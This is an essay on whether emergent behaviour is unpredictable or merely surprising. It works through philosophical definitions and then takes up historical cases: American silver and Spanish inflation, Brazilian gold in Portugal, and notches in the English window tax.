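# Is emergent behaviour unpredictable or merely surprising? Cases from silver and taxes to trained AI models

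## What "emergent", "unpredictable" and "surprising" mean

Philosophers and scientists call a property or behaviour emergent when a whole has it but its individual parts do not. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau gives the example of a cup of water, which is fluid and transparent although no single molecule in it can be either. People now apply the word to flocks of birds, market crashes, minds and computer programs, and they often also mean that nobody could have predicted the behaviour. That is a separate claim, and it may be true or the behaviour may only have surprised somebody. Much of the disagreement over emergence arises because people don't say whether they mean unpredictable or merely surprising.

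We can describe the water in the cup at the parts level, by listing its molecules and the forces between them, or at the system level, by saying that it pours.

### Effects that add up and effects that do not

John Stuart Mill drew the distinction before the word "emergent" was used for it, in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843). He started from mechanics, where the joint effect of several forces on a body is the sum of the effects each would have had alone. He then pointed out that much of nature does not work this way. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and the taste of sugar of lead is not the sum of the tastes of acetic acid and lead.

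In 1875 George Henry Lewes, an English philosopher and critic, gave the name "resultants" to effects that one can calculate by adding or subtracting their causes, and "emergents" to the rest. Weight is the plainest example of a resultant, as the encyclopedia article *Emergence* notes, because a body weighs as much as its parts combined. Lewes's *Resultants and Emergents* uses the example of heat. Heat added to heat gives a measurable total, but heat added to different substances makes one expand, another melt, another crystallise and another decompose, and it has yet another effect on the skin.

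In the sentence that introduced the term, which The Information Philosopher quotes, Lewes oddly calls an effect emergent when "we cannot always trace the steps of the process". This criterion depends on what we know, but water would still be unlike hydrogen if somebody traced every step. By the 1920s the biologist C. Lloyd Morgan, whose lectures the Gifford Archives hold, read Mill and Lewes as having contrasted additive, predictable properties with "new and unpredictable" ones. In his reading, being unlike the parts and being unpredictable had become a single idea.

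A whole can have a property that its parts lack, even when that property is predictable from the parts. No point on a circle has a shape, but anyone who knows that all the points are the same distance from a centre can immediately derive that they form a circle. Bedau, who gives this example, therefore calls the shape a resultant. He uses Lewes's term more broadly than Lewes did, for anything that can be predicted and explained from the components. David Chalmers (2002) observes in *Varieties of Emergence* that decks of cards and file cabinets also have properties that none of their parts have, so "emergent" would be an uncontroversial term if it meant only this.

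### Strong and weak emergence

The first disagreement is over whether facts about a system follow from facts about its parts. Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. Even a being with complete knowledge of the parts and unlimited powers of calculation could not derive them. In 1925, C. D. Broad believed that chemical compounds were emergent in this sense. Chalmers believes that only consciousness is, partly because a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. Bedau allows that strong emergence is possible but finds no evidence that it plays any role in contemporary science.

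Weakly emergent behaviour follows from the parts but is hard to derive from them. Writers disagree about how hard it has to be. Chalmers requires only that the behaviour be "unexpected" given the lower-level principles, so his definition depends on an observer. Bedau is stricter and requires that the behaviour be derivable only by simulation, that is, by applying the rules step by step.

The standard illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to the state of their neighbours. Some starting patterns produce "gliders", shapes that travel across the grid. Someone who has read only the rules may well not expect gliders. But the rules and the starting pattern determine where every glider will be, and a fair amount of calculation is enough to deduce it. Gliders are therefore weakly emergent, not strongly emergent.

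Only weak emergence is compatible with the view that physical facts fix all the others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*. In *What is emergence after all?*, Abbas Rizi (2025) holds that scientists almost always mean the weak kind. If so, a reader from philosophy who takes "emergent" in a scientific paper to mean "underivable" will almost always misread the paper's claim.

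### Could not, had no means to, did not

"Unpredictable" is also ambiguous. Chalmers borrows Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer operating system that overloads when about 35 people are using it. The number 35 is not part of the design. An engineer who calls the overload unpredictable could mean several things.

It might mean that no one could have derived the figure, even with full knowledge of the parts, their rules and their starting state. This is unpredictability in principle. Here the claim is false, since Chalmers counts the overload as deducible from the low-level facts, though perhaps with great difficulty.

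Or the engineer might mean that the behaviour was unpredictable in practice, which is to say that it could be derived, but people lacked the data, theory or computing power to do it. This could well be true of the operating system, and it could stop being true with a better method or a faster computer.

The engineer might also mean only that nobody predicted the overload, perhaps because it was hard to work out or because nobody tried.

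Each claim needs its own evidence. The claim that something is unpredictable in principle requires an argument about what follows from what, and no number of failed predictions can establish it. The claim that it is unpredictable in practice has to be checked against the theories and instruments of the time. The claim that nobody foresaw it has to be checked against people's forecasts, and a single person who wrote down the right answer in advance refutes it. If no one can derive something in principle, no one can derive it in practice, and people will foresee it only by luck. These implications do not hold in reverse, and the fact that nobody foresaw something proves very little about whether they could have.

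People still treat "did not predict" as if it meant "could not predict". *The Concept of Emergence in Complexity Science*, by Markus Christen and Laura Franklin, quotes the computer scientist John Holland's claim that "no extant analytical technique" will predict the existence of a glider. The word "extant" leaves open whether a future technique could. Christen and Franklin found the same ambiguity throughout the field, where few writers seemed confident whether predictions were impossible or only very hard. Their own example is the weather. Its particles may determine it completely, but forecasts still fail because small errors in measuring the starting state grow. According to *Emergence*, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim went further in 1948, arguing that the unpredictability of emergent phenomena is always relative to the knowledge available at the time.

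Being surprising is different from being unpredictable. An event surprises an observer when it goes against what that observer expected. Nobody is surprised by the winning numbers in a lottery, even though nobody foresees them. A result that one specialist predicted in print can astonish everyone who had not read the prediction.

### A test with surprise in it

*Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), by Edmund Ronald, Moshe Sipper and Mathieu Capcarrère, deliberately includes the observer in its account of emergence, whereas most definitions try to leave the observer out. The three thought that researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike systems that people build in software or as robots, used "emergence" too freely. They remark that a programmer debugs a bank's accounting program when it does something odd, while a researcher whose society of simulated creatures does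 something odd may just record "emergent behavior" and move on. They propose a test modelled on Alan Turing's test for intelligence, which replaced an argument about a definition with a procedure.

The procedure supposes a designer and an observer, who may be the same person. It certifies a behaviour as emergent if three conditions hold.

1. **Design.** The designer has constructed the system by describing local interactions between its components in a language, L1.
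2. **Observation.** The observer is fully aware of the design, but describes the behaviour of the whole running system, over a period of time, in a language L2.
3. **Surprise.** L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between the interactions programmed in L1 and the behaviour observed in L2 is not obvious to the observer, who therefore experiences surprise.

Amazement in a person who has never seen the rules does not count. The surprise has to survive full knowledge of the parts level.

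One of their cases is Langton's ant, a simulated creature on a grid of black and white cells. At each step, the ant moves forward one cell. If the new cell is black, the ant paints it white and turns left; if it is white, the ant paints it black and turns right. L1 consists of just these rules. After many thousands of moves, the ant starts to build a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends in one direction forever. Ronald and colleagues know the rules but still find the highway surprising, so it passes their test. A colony of simulated wasps also passes, because the nests they build look strikingly like real ones, although each wasp places bricks just by looking up the nearby arrangement in a table.

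A wall-following robot fails Ronald and colleagues' test for emergence. It has two built-in behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, which together keep it moving alongside a wall. The roboticist Luc Steels had called this emergent because nothing in the robot senses or controls its distance from the wall, and describing what it does requires a new category. Ronald and colleagues accept that the robot's design and its observed behaviour are described in different languages, but they find no surprise, because anyone who knows the two built-in behaviours can readily deduce that the robot will follow walls.

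Their remaining case is flocking. In 1987 Craig Reynolds published simulated birds that obey three rules: avoid crowding neighbours, match their average heading, and steer towards their average position. The flock parts around an obstacle and closes up behind it, and at the time this looked like a clear case of emergence. By 1999 the technique was so common in computer graphics that, the three suggest, it arguably no longer passed the test.

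They concede that people are easily surprised, so surprise alone doesn't show that behaviour is emergent. The deciding factor is how evanescent the surprise is, meaning how easily the observer can close the gap between L1 and L2. The verdict on flocking doesn't quite fit this criterion. Familiarity can wear away surprise without narrowing the gap, and people may have just got used to seeing flocks on screens rather than learned to derive a flock from the three rules.

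### Three grades of surprise

Ronald and Sipper came close to drawing this distinction in later work without Capcarrère. In *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life* (2000), they sorted surprise into three grades and illustrated them with invented scenarios. They returned to the scheme in *Surprise versus unsurprise* (2001).

Ordinary engineering aims to avoid surprises. When a mail cart follows a line painted on an office floor, the engineer who laid out the line knows where the cart will go.

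Unsurprising surprise is surprise that stays within known bounds. For example, an engineer uses simulated evolution to produce a robot that clears litter at night, and tests show that it removes 72% of what it finds. The engineer cannot fully explain this performance in terms of the robot's sensors, motors and control programs. The engineer remains amazed by it, but expected to be.

Surprising surprise takes the observer totally aback, and in engineering it is nearly always unpleasant. For example, a face-recognition network scores 98.5% in the laboratory but 2.3% on its first day at the door of city hall. The engineer works out that the lighting is different, which explains the failure at the system level. But the engineer still cannot explain it in terms of neurons and their connection strengths, and can only retrain the network on the spot.

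So surprise can fade because somebody explains the behaviour from the system's parts, or because people come to expect it without an explanation. Ronald and Sipper think that years of experience can also bring understanding, after which the emergence "subsides".

The test's inventors limit it to systems that people construct. It therefore does not cover a price rise or a revolution, since nobody wrote an L1 description of either. Neural networks are an in-between case, because people write the learning procedure but the learning sets the connection strengths. Ronald and Sipper treat those strengths as part of the design. They certify the networks as emergent because an observer who knows every connection strength still cannot fully explain how the network classifies patterns that were not in its training data.

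The 1999 paper suggests that a researcher who wants to claim surprise should write down what she expects before she looks. This applies to any kind of system. Without a record, she can easily remember being more or less surprised than she was.

### Whether surprise belongs in the definition

Bedau leaves the 1999 test out of his classification because it rests emergence on the "subjective basis of observer surprise", and he is comparing accounts that treat emergence as objective. Flocking shows the difficulty with relying on surprise, since Reynolds's three rules were the same in 1999 as in 1987 and only the audience had changed. Christen and Franklin object more bluntly that, under such definitions, a not-so-bright designer will end up with many emergent things and a cleverer one with none. Holland held the milder view that surprise is a useful guide to where emergence might be found, but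 that emergence does not go away once somebody understands it.

Chalmers had earlier taken an opposing view. In a newsgroup post, *Thoughts on emergence* (1990), he wrote that emergence "is a psychological property", which depends partly on what an observer finds interesting and hard to deduce. In his broadest definition there, a system built on certain principles turns out to have interesting properties that were not among the designer's goals. The operating system that overloads at 35 users fits this definition well.

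Bedau's view is better if the question is what a flock is like, because a fact about the flock should not depend on who is watching. Surprise is still worth recording as evidence of what the observers' theories had led them to expect. If people who know all the rules remain surprised by the behaviour, that is some evidence, though not proof, that it is hard to derive from them.

### How researchers use the word

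Christen and Franklin also emailed 32 questions to students at the 2002 summer school of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre in New Mexico for research on complex systems, and to researchers at the institute. 93% of students and 67% of researchers agreed that the concept of emergence is important for the science of complexity and that the science should try to understand it better. 15% of students and 33% of researchers called "emergence" a buzzword to avoid, and 22% of students and 16% of researchers thought it a filler term, to be replaced once the thing it describes is understood.

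Only 32 of 60 students and 6 of 50 researchers replied, so "33% of researchers" is two people and "16%" is one. Christen and Franklin advise substantial hesitation about the results. More telling than the percentages is that students who had come to the same school to study the same subject disagreed on whether emergence is a matter of principle or of current ignorance. Asked whether emergent things can be reduced to the lower level, they split almost evenly between "yes, now", "yes, in time" and "never".

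Since then the word has spread. Rizi used Google's counts to plot how often it appears in English-language books from 1900 to 2022, and found "emergence" and "emergent" rising well above related terms such as "reductionism" and "complex systems". He calls it a popular buzzword. The counts include both the technical sense and the ordinary one, as when a nation emerges, so they show only that the word is popular. Rizi proposes tying the term to something checkable. On his account, emergence is present when one can discard most of the detail about the parts and still make predictions from the few quantities that remain, such as the temperature of a gas.

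### The complaint that it explains nothing

The best-known criticism of the word "emergent" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). He argues that if emergent phenomena are those that arise from the interaction of many lower-level elements, then everything larger than a quark is emergent. By that definition, calling a market crash emergent is about as informative as saying that it is not a quark. He objects mainly to offering "Intelligence is an emergent phenomenon" as an explanation, because a person who accepts it can make no new predictions yet feels that a question has been answered. He recommends deleting "emergent", or replacing it with "magical", and checking whether the sentence has lost any information.

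He makes an exception for "emerges from" when a specific model follows, as when someone says that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms and names the theory that governs them.

The best answer, *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* (2017) by the pseudonymous DragonGod, compares "emergent" with "recursive". Someone who learns that quicksort, a method for sorting lists, is recursive cannot yet write the program, but knows what kind of program to look for. Similarly, calling consciousness an emergent property of the brain means that it comes from the interaction of neurons and that no single neuron is conscious to any degree. This claim has content because it could turn out to be false.

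A commenter objected that weighing more than a kilogram would then be an emergent property of the brain too, since no neuron weighs that much. Another quoted Yudkowsky's 2009 reply that many people had told him the word has a useful meaning, but the meaning was different every time. The Santa Fe answers tend to support him. "Recursive" narrows the search because programmers agree on what it means, whereas "emergent" does so only when the speaker also says which property the parts lack and how their interaction is supposed to produce it. The word is usually unnecessary once those details are given.

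### Four questions for any case

It is therefore more useful to ask four questions about each case than to argue about the label in general.

1. **Is there a pattern at the system level that the parts lack?** This is the minimum for calling anything emergent, and it is usually easy to meet.
2. **Could anyone have derived it beforehand, and how?** A line of arithmetic, a theory already in print, a simulation and a small trial are all ways of deriving something, and they differ a great deal in what they cost and in when they became available.
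3. **Who foresaw it, and who was surprised?** The answer should consist of people and dates, taken where possible from what they wrote before the event.
4. **Did the surprise fade once somebody explained the behaviour, or once it happened again?** If it faded on explanation, the gap between the parts and the whole was one that people could close. If it faded only on repetition, they may have done no more than get used to it.

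## American silver and rising prices in Spain

Between the 1510s and the 1640s, prices in Spain, measured in silver, rose by a factor of about three and a half. This inflation affected most of western Europe, and historians call it the Price Revolution. It was slow by modern standards, at just under 1% a year in Spain, but it lasted about 130 years, longer than any other European inflation. The usual explanation is the silver that Spain shipped home from its American colonies.

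In *Hamilton and the Price Revolution*, the economic historian John Munro sets out the order of events. Prices began to rise in about 1516–20. Importers had to register their treasure at Seville, where hardly any American silver arrived during the 1520s and only about 5,100 kg a year in 1531–35. The Spanish opened the mines of Potosí, in present-day Bolivia, in 1545 and those of Zacatecas, in Mexico, in 1546. Registered imports averaged about 18,700 kg a year in 1546–50. Miners then began to extract the silver with mercury, at Zacatecas from the mid-1550s and at Potosí from 1572, and imports peaked at about 273,700 kg a year in 1591–95.

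Earl Hamilton, an American economic historian, published the import figures in 1934, along with long series of Spanish prices and wages. He and his wife had spent 30,750 hours collecting and processing data from manuscripts. The import figures have held up well. They total 16.9 million kg between 1551 and 1660, close to the 17.1 million kg that later research estimated for the combined output of Potosí and Zacatecas.

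### How more coins raise prices

Economists write the link between money and prices as MV = PY. M is the amount of money in the country, and V, its velocity, is the number of times a year that the average coin pays for newly produced goods. P is the price level, the average price of those goods, and Y is their quantity. MV is therefore the total that buyers spend on these goods in a year, and PY is the total that sellers receive for them. The two must be equal because every purchase is also a sale.

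Suppose a country has 1,000 coins and each changes hands four times a year, so people spend 4,000 coins a year. If they buy 2,000 sacks of grain, a sack costs 2 coins. If ships then bring in another 1,000 coins and nothing else changes, people spend 8,000 coins on the same 2,000 sacks, and the price doubles to 4. But other things usually do change. If farmers respond by growing 2,500 sacks, the price rises only to 3.2 coins. If people also hold on to their coins for longer, so that each changes hands three times a year, the price rises only to 2.4, a fifth more than before the money doubled.

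The equation holds in all of these cases, so by itself it predicts nothing. Edo and Melitz (2019), in *The Primary Cause of European Inflation in 1500-1700*, complain that it is hard to reason about what people do from a formula that is true by definition. The equation becomes a theory, the quantity theory of money, with the added assumption that velocity and output do not change enough to cancel out a change in the money supply.

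*Reconstruction of the Spanish money supply, 1492–1810* (Chen, Palma and Ward, 2021) estimates each term in the equation. Spain's stock of gold and silver coin grew an estimated 15.7 times over those three centuries, although about nine-tenths of the American metal that came in left again. Output grew 2.8 times, prices in silver rose 4.95 times, and velocity ended about 11% lower than it began. In the paper's breakdown of the combined changes in money, output and velocity, money accounts for 70%, output for 26% and velocity for 3%.

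That is good support for the quantity theory over the long run. But nobody recorded velocity, so Chen and colleagues calculate it from the other three figures in the equation, and any error in those figures affects the result. Velocity could also have risen in the sixteenth century and fallen back later, which a comparison of 1492 with 1810 would miss.

Prices rise in this process without anyone deciding that they should. A merchant comes home with a chest of silver and pays a little over the usual price for cloth because he can afford to. The weaver then buys more bread. The baker sells out by noon and charges more the next day. If only one baker raised her prices, her customers would go next door, but the baker next door has sold out too. A person whose coins doubled while other people's did not could buy twice as much, but when everyone's coins double, there is no more bread than before,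 so the extra money goes into higher prices.

The price level is a property of the whole economy, since no single sale has one. It is close to what Lewes called a resultant, because one can calculate it by simple averaging, but its rise came from many bargains in which no one was trying to raise it.

### Who worked it out, and when

In 1556 Martín de Azpilcueta made the earliest known statement that American treasure had raised Spanish prices. He was a cleric of the School of Salamanca, a group of Spanish scholars who wrote on money and trade. He observed that goods and labour had cost far less in Spain before the discovery of the Indies "flooded the country with gold and silver".

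Ten years later Jean de Malestroit, a councillor to the French king, instead blamed the rise in French prices on debasement, the practice of putting less silver into coins of the same face value. His guess was sensible, because debasement had driven the inflations of the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. The philosopher Jean Bodin replied in 1568 that the main cause was silver from America. Most authorities still credit Bodin with the idea.

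Hamilton read many Spanish treatises and letters and was astounded to find no sixteenth-century Spaniard who had connected American silver with rising prices. He had missed Azpilcueta, whose remark Marjorie Grice-Hutchinson published in 1952. A careful scholar can search for years and still wrongly conclude that nobody understood something at the time.

Prices had already been rising for more than thirty years when Azpilcueta explained why, so he did not foresee the start of the rise, and there is no sign that anyone else did. But most of the silver had yet to arrive. Imports averaged about 27,100 kg a year in 1556–60 and were ten times as large by the early 1590s. A reader who accepted Azpilcueta's explanation and heard in the 1570s that mercury was increasing Potosí's silver output had good reason to expect prices to keep rising, as they did.

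The inflation was therefore always predictable in principle, but for the first few decades it was unpredictable in practice, because the people living through it did not have the theory, or at least left no record of applying it to American metal. From 1556 the theory was in print, and anyone who had read it could predict the direction of prices.

Predicting how far prices would rise was harder, because it required knowing how much silver would leave Spain again, how fast output would grow and how long people would keep their coins before spending them. Historians still argue about all three. After four decades of studying European prices from about 1100 to 1914, Munro concluded that increases in the money supply virtually always brought some inflation, but that prices usually rose proportionally less than the money supply and no general rule gives the size of the rise.

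The surprise faded once people had an explanation. In 1776 Adam Smith wrote that the American mines seemed to have been "the sole cause" of silver's fall in value against grain. They were not the only cause, but the economists who followed him treated his explanation as common knowledge.

### Prices that rose before the silver came

The timing makes it hard to attribute the start of Spain's inflation to American silver. Munro (1999), in *The Monetary Origins of the ‘Price Revolution’*, dates the start of sustained inflation to about 1516–20 in north-western Europe and 1521–25 in Spain, some thirty years before large amounts of American silver reached Europe.

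Hamilton knew this from his own tables. He wrote that demand from the colonies, the growth of credit and silver from German mines were important causes of rising prices at the beginning of the sixteenth century. For the end of the century, he added an epidemic and the over-issue of *vellon*, a copper coinage. He treated American treasure as the main cause only from about 1535 to 1600, at most half of the Price Revolution. Munro admits that he and many colleagues misread Hamilton on this point for years. Hamilton was partly to blame, because he also wrote that American gold and silver "precipitated the Price Revolution".

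Within those limits his case is fairly strong. If the average for 1501–10 is 100, Spanish prices in silver stood at 99 in 1511–15, 132 in 1531–35, 321 in 1596–1600 and 343 in 1646–50. Roughly three-quarters of the whole rise took place between the early 1530s and 1600. American silver cannot explain the early inflation, but in Spain that was the smaller part of the rise.

Hamilton's method is easier to criticise. He relied on a chart showing treasure imports and prices rising together and never calculated a correlation. Ingrid Hammarström objected that the chart compares each year's imports with the price level, whereas the quantity theory concerns the total stock of money. Hamilton could not have calculated that stock, because there are no records of how much treasure left Spain each year. Chen and colleagues had to use rough estimates of the outflow.

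Munro also attributes the early rise to silver, but from central Europe. In the middle of the fifteenth century coin was scarce and prices were falling, so each gram of silver bought more. This made it worth improving the mines of Saxony, Bohemia, Hungary and the Tyrol, where shafts had long flooded and no one could separate the silver in the ore from the copper. Better pumps and tunnels drained the shafts, and smelting the ore with lead separated the metals. By Munro's conservative count, output rose from about 13,000 kg a year in 1471–75 to 55,700 kg in 1536–40. American imports did not overtake that figure until the early 1560s.

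If the silver boom began in the 1460s, the fifty-year delay before prices rose needs explaining. Munro argues that merchants in Venice sent much of the early silver to the eastern Mediterranean to pay for spices and cotton, until Ottoman conquests disrupted that trade and more of the metal went to Antwerp. Growing economies absorbed much of the silver that stayed in Europe, and the mines did not produce really large quantities until about 1510.

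No records show where the silver went, so Munro infers its route from copper, which came out of the same mines. Venice took 32% of the copper in 1491–95 and under 4% in 1511–15, while Antwerp's share rose from 5% to 58%. The copper shares are reasonable, though indirect, evidence of where the silver went.

Credit grew as well. In 1507 a court in Antwerp began to protect people who had bought somebody else's debt, so merchants could pass written promises to pay from hand to hand, much like money. Bankers even lent more when they expected a treasure fleet to arrive.

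Malestroit was wrong about how the inflation started. The coinages of Spain, England, the Low Countries and France were nearly stable when prices began to rise sharply, and Henry VIII's drastic debasement in England did not begin until 1542.

Other historians attribute more of the price rise to velocity, the rate at which money changes hands. Jack Goldstone argued that velocity rose as English towns and markets grew and people traded with many more partners. This would be unusual, because velocity normally falls when the money supply grows. Nicholas Mayhew checked English data from 1300 to 1700 and found that velocity fell in every period of monetary expansion except the Price Revolution.

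If someone in 1510 had known the quantity theory, they could therefore have predicted the inflation, but only by following events in Saxony and Venice, because a prediction based on the ships at Seville would have had the wrong date.

### Population as a rival cause

Many historians do not think money was the main cause. Edo and Melitz summarise their argument fairly. Epidemics became rarer and the weather was good, so the population grew faster than the harvest and food prices rose. Families could not easily cut back on bread, so they spent coins they would otherwise have kept, and this pushed up prices in general. The timing fits well, since population and prices rose together and levelled off together after about 1660, while inflows of precious metal kept rising.

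Munro objects that population pressure does not fit the timing of the early price rise. England had about 2.3 million people in the early 1520s, half the lowest estimate for 1300. The country had once fed at least twice as many people, so it was hardly running out of land, yet English prices rose by half between 1496–1500 and 1521–25.

He also thinks the argument confuses two kinds of price rise. A growing population can make grain dearer compared with cloth without making everything dearer. The economist Deirdre McCloskey had pointed out in 1972 that more people produce more goods, and if M and V stay the same while Y goes up, P has to fall. This is correct, but it does not refute the version that Edo and Melitz describe, in which families run down their savings, because there V goes up.

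Edo and Melitz then tested both explanations on annual English figures for 1500–1700. They estimated how far prices followed earlier changes in population and in the silver entering Europe, while allowing for output, the growth of towns, government spending, years of high mortality and the climate. They found population and silver about equally important. Silver from both American and European mines also explained prices better than American silver alone, as Munro would expect.

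The test covers only England. If Spain was similar, anyone who forecast prices from the treasure fleets alone would have correctly predicted a rise, but the silver would have accounted for only about half of it.

### Richer by 1600, poorer by 1750

Spain also became poorer, and some economists blame the silver. Rising prices alone do not make a country poorer, so this is a second system-level effect. It is less obvious than the price rise because people who receive a fortune do not expect it to leave them worse off.

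*American treasure and the decline of Spain* (Charotti, Palma and Pereira dos Santos, 2022; published in the *European Economic Review* in 2025) is the fullest attempt to measure the treasure's effect on Spain. Nobody can observe what Spain would have been like if it had not been the first to receive the treasure, so the three economists used a method called synthetic control to build a stand-in from other countries.

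They took annual figures for England, France, Italy and Sweden and found the weighted average of the four that had most closely matched Spain from 1400 to 1500. For income per head, the best weights were 73% England, 12% Sweden, 9% Italy and 6% France. They kept these weights fixed and calculated the average up to 1750. In an invented example where each country's income in 1500 is set at 100, income in some later year might be 110 in England, 100 in Sweden and France, and 90 in Italy. The weighted average is then about 106. If Spain's actual income is 120, the estimated effect of the treasure is 14 points.

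England and France also received American silver, mainly through trade with Spain and Spanish military spending abroad. The stand-in therefore represents a Spain that got its silver second-hand, as they did, rather than a Spain in a world without American silver.

Income per head in Spain peaked at close to 40% above the stand-in by 1600 and reached a low of 40% below it by 1750. The average gain over 1550–1600 was about 12%, and the average loss over 1650–1750 was about 17%. By the middle of the seventeenth century, prices had risen by up to 200% more in Spain than in the stand-in, but the gap had closed by 1750.

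Charotti and colleagues call this a resource curse, the economists' term for natural wealth that leaves a country worse off. High prices at home made Spanish goods expensive abroad and foreign goods cheap in Spain, so exporters lost customers. The port of Santander shipped 17,000 sacks of wool a year in the 1570s but only 605 by 1622. The silver also gave the Crown an income it did not have to negotiate for. The Crown fought long wars in Italy and the Netherlands, and by the mid-seventeenth century it called parliaments only for ceremonies.

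The evidence is weaker for these mechanisms than for the decline. *Treasure, competitiveness, and institutions* (Bonfatti, Brzezinski and colleagues, 2021) stated that economists understood both mechanisms well in theory but lacked the local price data to test them for Spain. It proposed collecting such data to see whether Andalusia, where the treasure landed, suffered most.

The size of the effect is also open to doubt. Rodolfo Campos (2023), in *Discussion*, a commentary for a seminar at Spain's central bank, pointed out that other things besides silver changed after 1500. New crops, diseases and colonies arrived in the same period. An economist could use the same calculation to estimate the potato's effect on Spain and get the same answer.

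Campos adds that the method suits an event with a clear date, but silver arrived gradually. Charotti and colleagues repeated their work with 1530 as the starting point and got similar results. This eases the concern about the date, but the analysis still treats small and large inflows of silver alike.

His most technical objection is that the comparison countries received different amounts of silver, so the estimate depends on which of them are in the mixture that stands in for Spain. If England received a fifth as much silver as Spain, for instance, a mixture that is 73% English includes a good deal of the effect it is supposed to exclude.

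Some of the 40% loss by 1750 may also reflect growth in England rather than decline in Spain. *Goldilocks*, a study of American precious metals and the rise of the West, found that the metals encouraged growth in the countries that received them second-hand by stimulating trade and investment. The pattern of a boom followed by a long decline is more certain than either 40% figure.

### Whether prices rose most in Spain or least

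The price result seems to contradict Munro, who found that between 1511–15 and 1646–50 prices rose 3.47 times in Spain, 6.77 times in southern England and 7.36 times in Brabant, the region around Antwerp. By these figures Spain's inflation was the mildest of the three, though Hamilton had believed it was the worst in Europe.

But Munro's Spanish figure is in silver, while those for England and Brabant are in coin. English silver coins lost 35.5% of their silver over the period, so a 6.77-fold price rise in coin is about a 4.4-fold rise in silver (6.77 × 0.645). Brabant's silver coins lost 48.5%, so a 7.36-fold rise in coin is about a 3.8-fold rise in silver (7.36 × 0.515). Spain did not reduce the silver in its silver coins, but it issued copper coins from 1599, and Munro also gives the rise in Spanish prices in copper coin.

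| Rise in prices, 1511–15 to 1646–50 | In local coin | In silver |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 4.61 times | 3.47 times |
| Southern England | 6.77 times | about 4.4 times |
| Brabant | 7.36 times | about 3.8 times |

Debasement accounts for most of the difference between the countries, so Malestroit was partly right. Spain still comes last in both columns. But Charotti and colleagues, who measure every country's prices in silver, find Spanish prices well above a weighted average of prices in England (41%), France (35%) and Sweden (25%), with a tiny negative weight on Italy. Converting all prices to silver reduces the disagreement but does not resolve it.

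Their "200%" may also sound larger than it is, because they plot the gap as the difference between two indices that both start at 100 in 1500. If Spain's index were 400 and the stand-in's were 200, the gap would be 200 points, but Spanish prices would be only double the stand-in's.

Differences in how the price series were built probably explain some of what is left. Hamilton found no household budgets showing how much people spent on each item, so he gave every commodity equal weight. The English and Brabantine indices give food about three-quarters of the weight or more, and food prices rose faster than most. Hamilton guessed that his method understated the rise in the cost of living by a tenth at most. Adding a tenth would bring Spain's price rise level with Brabant's but still below England's. Charotti and colleagues use a newer Spanish series, and their comparison includes France and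 Sweden but not Brabant.

It is therefore safer to say that silver raised prices across Europe than that it raised them most in Spain.

### Portugal's gold

In 1752 the philosopher David Hume remarked that industry had grown in every nation of Europe except those that owned the American mines. Portugal was by then one of those owners. Prospectors had found gold in Brazil in about 1694, and production reached around 14,000 kg a year in the mid-eighteenth century.

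In 1701 João de Lencastre, a Portuguese colonial administrator, warned that in the long run Brazil's gold would benefit England or the Netherlands instead of Portugal, just as Spain's silver had enriched other countries. The gold had then been arriving for only a few years.

For several decades the gold made Portugal richer. Meat, eggs and other goods that were hard to ship rose in price by about 30% compared with goods traded abroad, and Portuguese manufacturers struggled to compete. Yearly imports from England grew from £355,000 around 1700 to £1.3 million in the late 1750s. Kedrosky and Palma (2025), in *The Cross of Gold*, used synthetic control to estimate that by 1800 income per head was 40% lower than it would have been without the gold. The objections to the Spanish estimate apply here too. Portugal also signed a trade treaty with England in 1703 and lost much of Lisbon to an earthquake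 in 1755, and the method cannot easily separate the effects of these events from those of the gold.

Lencastre based his forecast on the example of Spain, and expected the same thing to happen again. He did not derive it from the behaviour of miners, merchants and weavers. The example was enough for him to get the direction right, but he could not have used it to predict how large the loss would be.

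The warning made little difference. Private owners held most of the gold, and each gained by bringing it home and spending it on cheap English cloth, regardless of the effect on Portuguese weavers. The Crown took its share in taxes and did not summon parliament once in the eighteenth century. By the time the Marquis of Pombal, who ran the government from about 1755, tried to revive industry with import bans and royal factories, almost all of the country's earlier factories had failed.

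## Tax loopholes: bricked-up windows and black liquor

Unlike the rules that raised prices in Spain, tax laws are written and published before anyone acts on them, so in principle anyone can read a new tax law and work out how people will respond. A loophole is a way of paying less tax, or collecting a payment, that fits the wording of the law but defeats its purpose.

### The window tax

In 1696 the English government needed money to replace the country's clipped silver coins, so Parliament began to tax houses by their number of windows, as a proxy for their value. Collectors had entered people's homes to count fireplaces for an earlier tax on hearths, but they could count windows from the street. The window tax lasted until 1851.

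From 1747 to 1757, a house with fewer than ten windows paid no window tax. A house with 10 to 14 windows paid 6 pence per window, one with 15 to 19 paid 9 pence, and one with 20 or more paid 12 pence. The rate applied to every window in the house, not just those above the threshold.

| Windows in the house | Total tax (pence a year) | Tax added by the last window |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 |
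| 11 | 66 | 6 |
| 14 | 84 | 6 |
| 15 | 135 | 51 |
| 19 | 171 | 9 |
| 20 | 240 | 69 |

Economists call these jumps notches. At a notch, a small change in what someone does causes a large change in the tax they owe. Notches are rare. Modern income taxes mostly have kinks, where a higher rate applies only to income above the threshold, so earning one more dollar never adds more than a fraction of that dollar in tax. The tenth window added 60 pence, or a quarter of a pound, to the tax owed when the average income was a little under £20 a year.

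The tax schedule is enough to predict roughly what householders would do. Someone who wanted ten windows would usually stop at nine. Someone who wanted twelve had to decide whether three more windows were worth 72 pence a year plus the cost of installing them. Someone who wanted thirty would probably pay the tax. There should be unusually many houses with 9, 14 or 19 windows and unusually few with 10, 15 or 20.

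Oates and Schwab (2014), in *The Window Tax*, checked this against tax records for 493 houses, most of them in Ludlow, a market town near the Welsh border. Of these houses, 18.4% had nine windows and only 4.6% had ten; 16.6% had fourteen and 1.8% had fifteen; and 7.1% had nineteen and 0.7% had twenty. A longer working paper of the same title, Schwab and Oates (2014), gives slightly different shares, such as 18.9% and 4.3% for nine and ten windows, but shows the same pattern.

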